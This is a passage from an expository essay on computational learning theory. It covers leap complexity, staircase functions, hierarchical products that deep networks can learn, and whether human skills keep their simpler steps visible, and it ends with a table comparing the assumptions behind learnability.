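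They conjecture that, for nearly all functions that depend on a fixed number of the d input variables, training a standard network takes about d^max(L, 2) time, where L is the leap complexity. With 100 variables, this is about 10,000 units of computation for the four-step staircase, 100 million for the lone product of four variables, and 10^20 for a lone product of ten. They prove a version of the conjecture for a particular class of functions, using a two-layer network and a modified training method.

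Adding one intermediate product can greatly reduce training time. By their estimate, learning z₁z₂…z₆ alone takes about d⁵ training steps, or ten billion for d = 100. If the function also contains z₁z₂z₃, this drops to about d², or 10,000. During training, the error stays almost constant until the network finds the next group of variables, then falls sharply. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reports that the largest leap also governs the difficulty in a more general setting.

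Low leap complexity excludes pseudorandom functions. If the complexity is at most L and the weights aren't tiny, the responses must correlate noticeably with some product of at most L variables, and a tester can check all of these products in about n^L time. A truly random function would almost certainly have no such correlation, so the test would distinguish it from a keyed function that had one. High leap complexity doesn't prove that a function is pseudorandom, since a learner that solves linear equations can find a single product of many variables from noiseless examples.

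### Building with larger pieces

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) extends the guarantee to functions whose products grow much faster, because each new product can combine a fixed number of earlier ones instead of adding a single variable. With eight variables, for example, a function might contain the four pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈, the two larger products x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the product of all eight.

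In a function of this kind with 1,024 variables, the longest product contains all of them, and in principle any of 2^1024 products might be present. But a learner that first tests all pairs of variables, keeps the 512 pairs that matter, then tests pairs of those, and so on, finds the longest product after about 700,000 tests. Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn functions built this way in polynomial time. Networks with a fixed number of layers and suitably limited weights cannot come close to the right values for some of these functions.

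These functions have much of their weight on high-degree products, so they are sensitive to noise and the low-degree algorithm fails on them. They are still learnable because their simpler parts remain visible in the output. Li and Mossel's results about deep hierarchies are therefore compatible with efficient learning when the response reveals the intermediate levels.

### Whether human skills have visible lower steps

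Many human skills develop in an order that looks like a staircase. Children recognise letters before they read words, and count before they add. The acceleration in word learning that Frank found may be another example.

The theorems, however, concern the finished function, not the order in which someone acquired it. A simpler pattern helps the learner only if it still affects the recorded responses. Some early stages remain visible. For example, an adult who can follow a complicated argument also responds sensibly to simple sentences, and a chess master's moves still follow the basic rules. Others disappear, as when a fluent reader no longer sounds out letters or a person who once found a route by trial and error now just follows it. A learner that sees only adults' responses may therefore have to learn in one large step a skill that a child learned in small ones.

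Records from people of different ages and abilities can restore some of the missing steps. Textbooks, children's stories and beginners' questions contain simpler versions of what experts do. A learner that sees these records has a better chance than one that sees only expert behaviour, though nobody has shown that they supply every missing step.

Learners can predict people better than chance, which is only limited evidence for gradual build-up. It shows that some first steps are easy, as Centaur's results do for choices in psychology experiments. But a response could depend partly on an obvious habit and partly on a keyed function, in which case a learner would quickly pick up the habit and then stop improving. This would look much like the long flat stretch before a large leap, so a plateau in training isn't enough to tell whether the learner faces a keyed function or a large leap.

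The theorems also assume independent random variables, whereas features of real situations are strongly related, which could make learning easier or harder. The results on leap complexity further require that only a fixed number of variables matter, while the other two guarantees instead limit the number of products. Gradual build-up is still the most promising of these assumptions for everyday behaviour, because it allows exact, sensitive responses and doesn't require a record of silent thoughts. It has clear exceptions, such as a memorised arbitrary password in which no part gives any clue to the rest.

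A computation can satisfy one of these assumptions without the others. A majority vote is stable even if nobody sees how the voters decided. The functions studied by Ren and colleagues build up gradually but are unstable. A cipher chip is neither stable nor gradual, but it is easy to learn if it prints the value on every wire. Different parts of human behaviour could therefore be learnable for different reasons.

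| Assumption | Guarantee | What it excludes | Evidence about people | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a situation rarely change the response | Learning in time of about n^(O(1/ε)) if all combinations are equally likely and sensitivity is at most proportional to the noise | Pseudorandom functions and parities of many variables | Many everyday choices seem stable, but neural noise is weak evidence | Arithmetic, the word "not", mental ciphers |
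| The record shows every intermediate step | Learning in polynomial time for any efficient computation | Hidden keys and other unseen steps | Good for written calculations and proofs, poor for most other thought | Silent thought, mistaken explanations |
| Complicated patterns build on simpler ones that are visible in the responses | Learning in polynomial time by suitable neural networks if the inputs are random | Pseudorandom functions and long products with no shorter ones beside them | Many skills have simpler parts that remain visible, but nobody has measured their leaps | Memorised passwords, skills whose early stages have disappeared |
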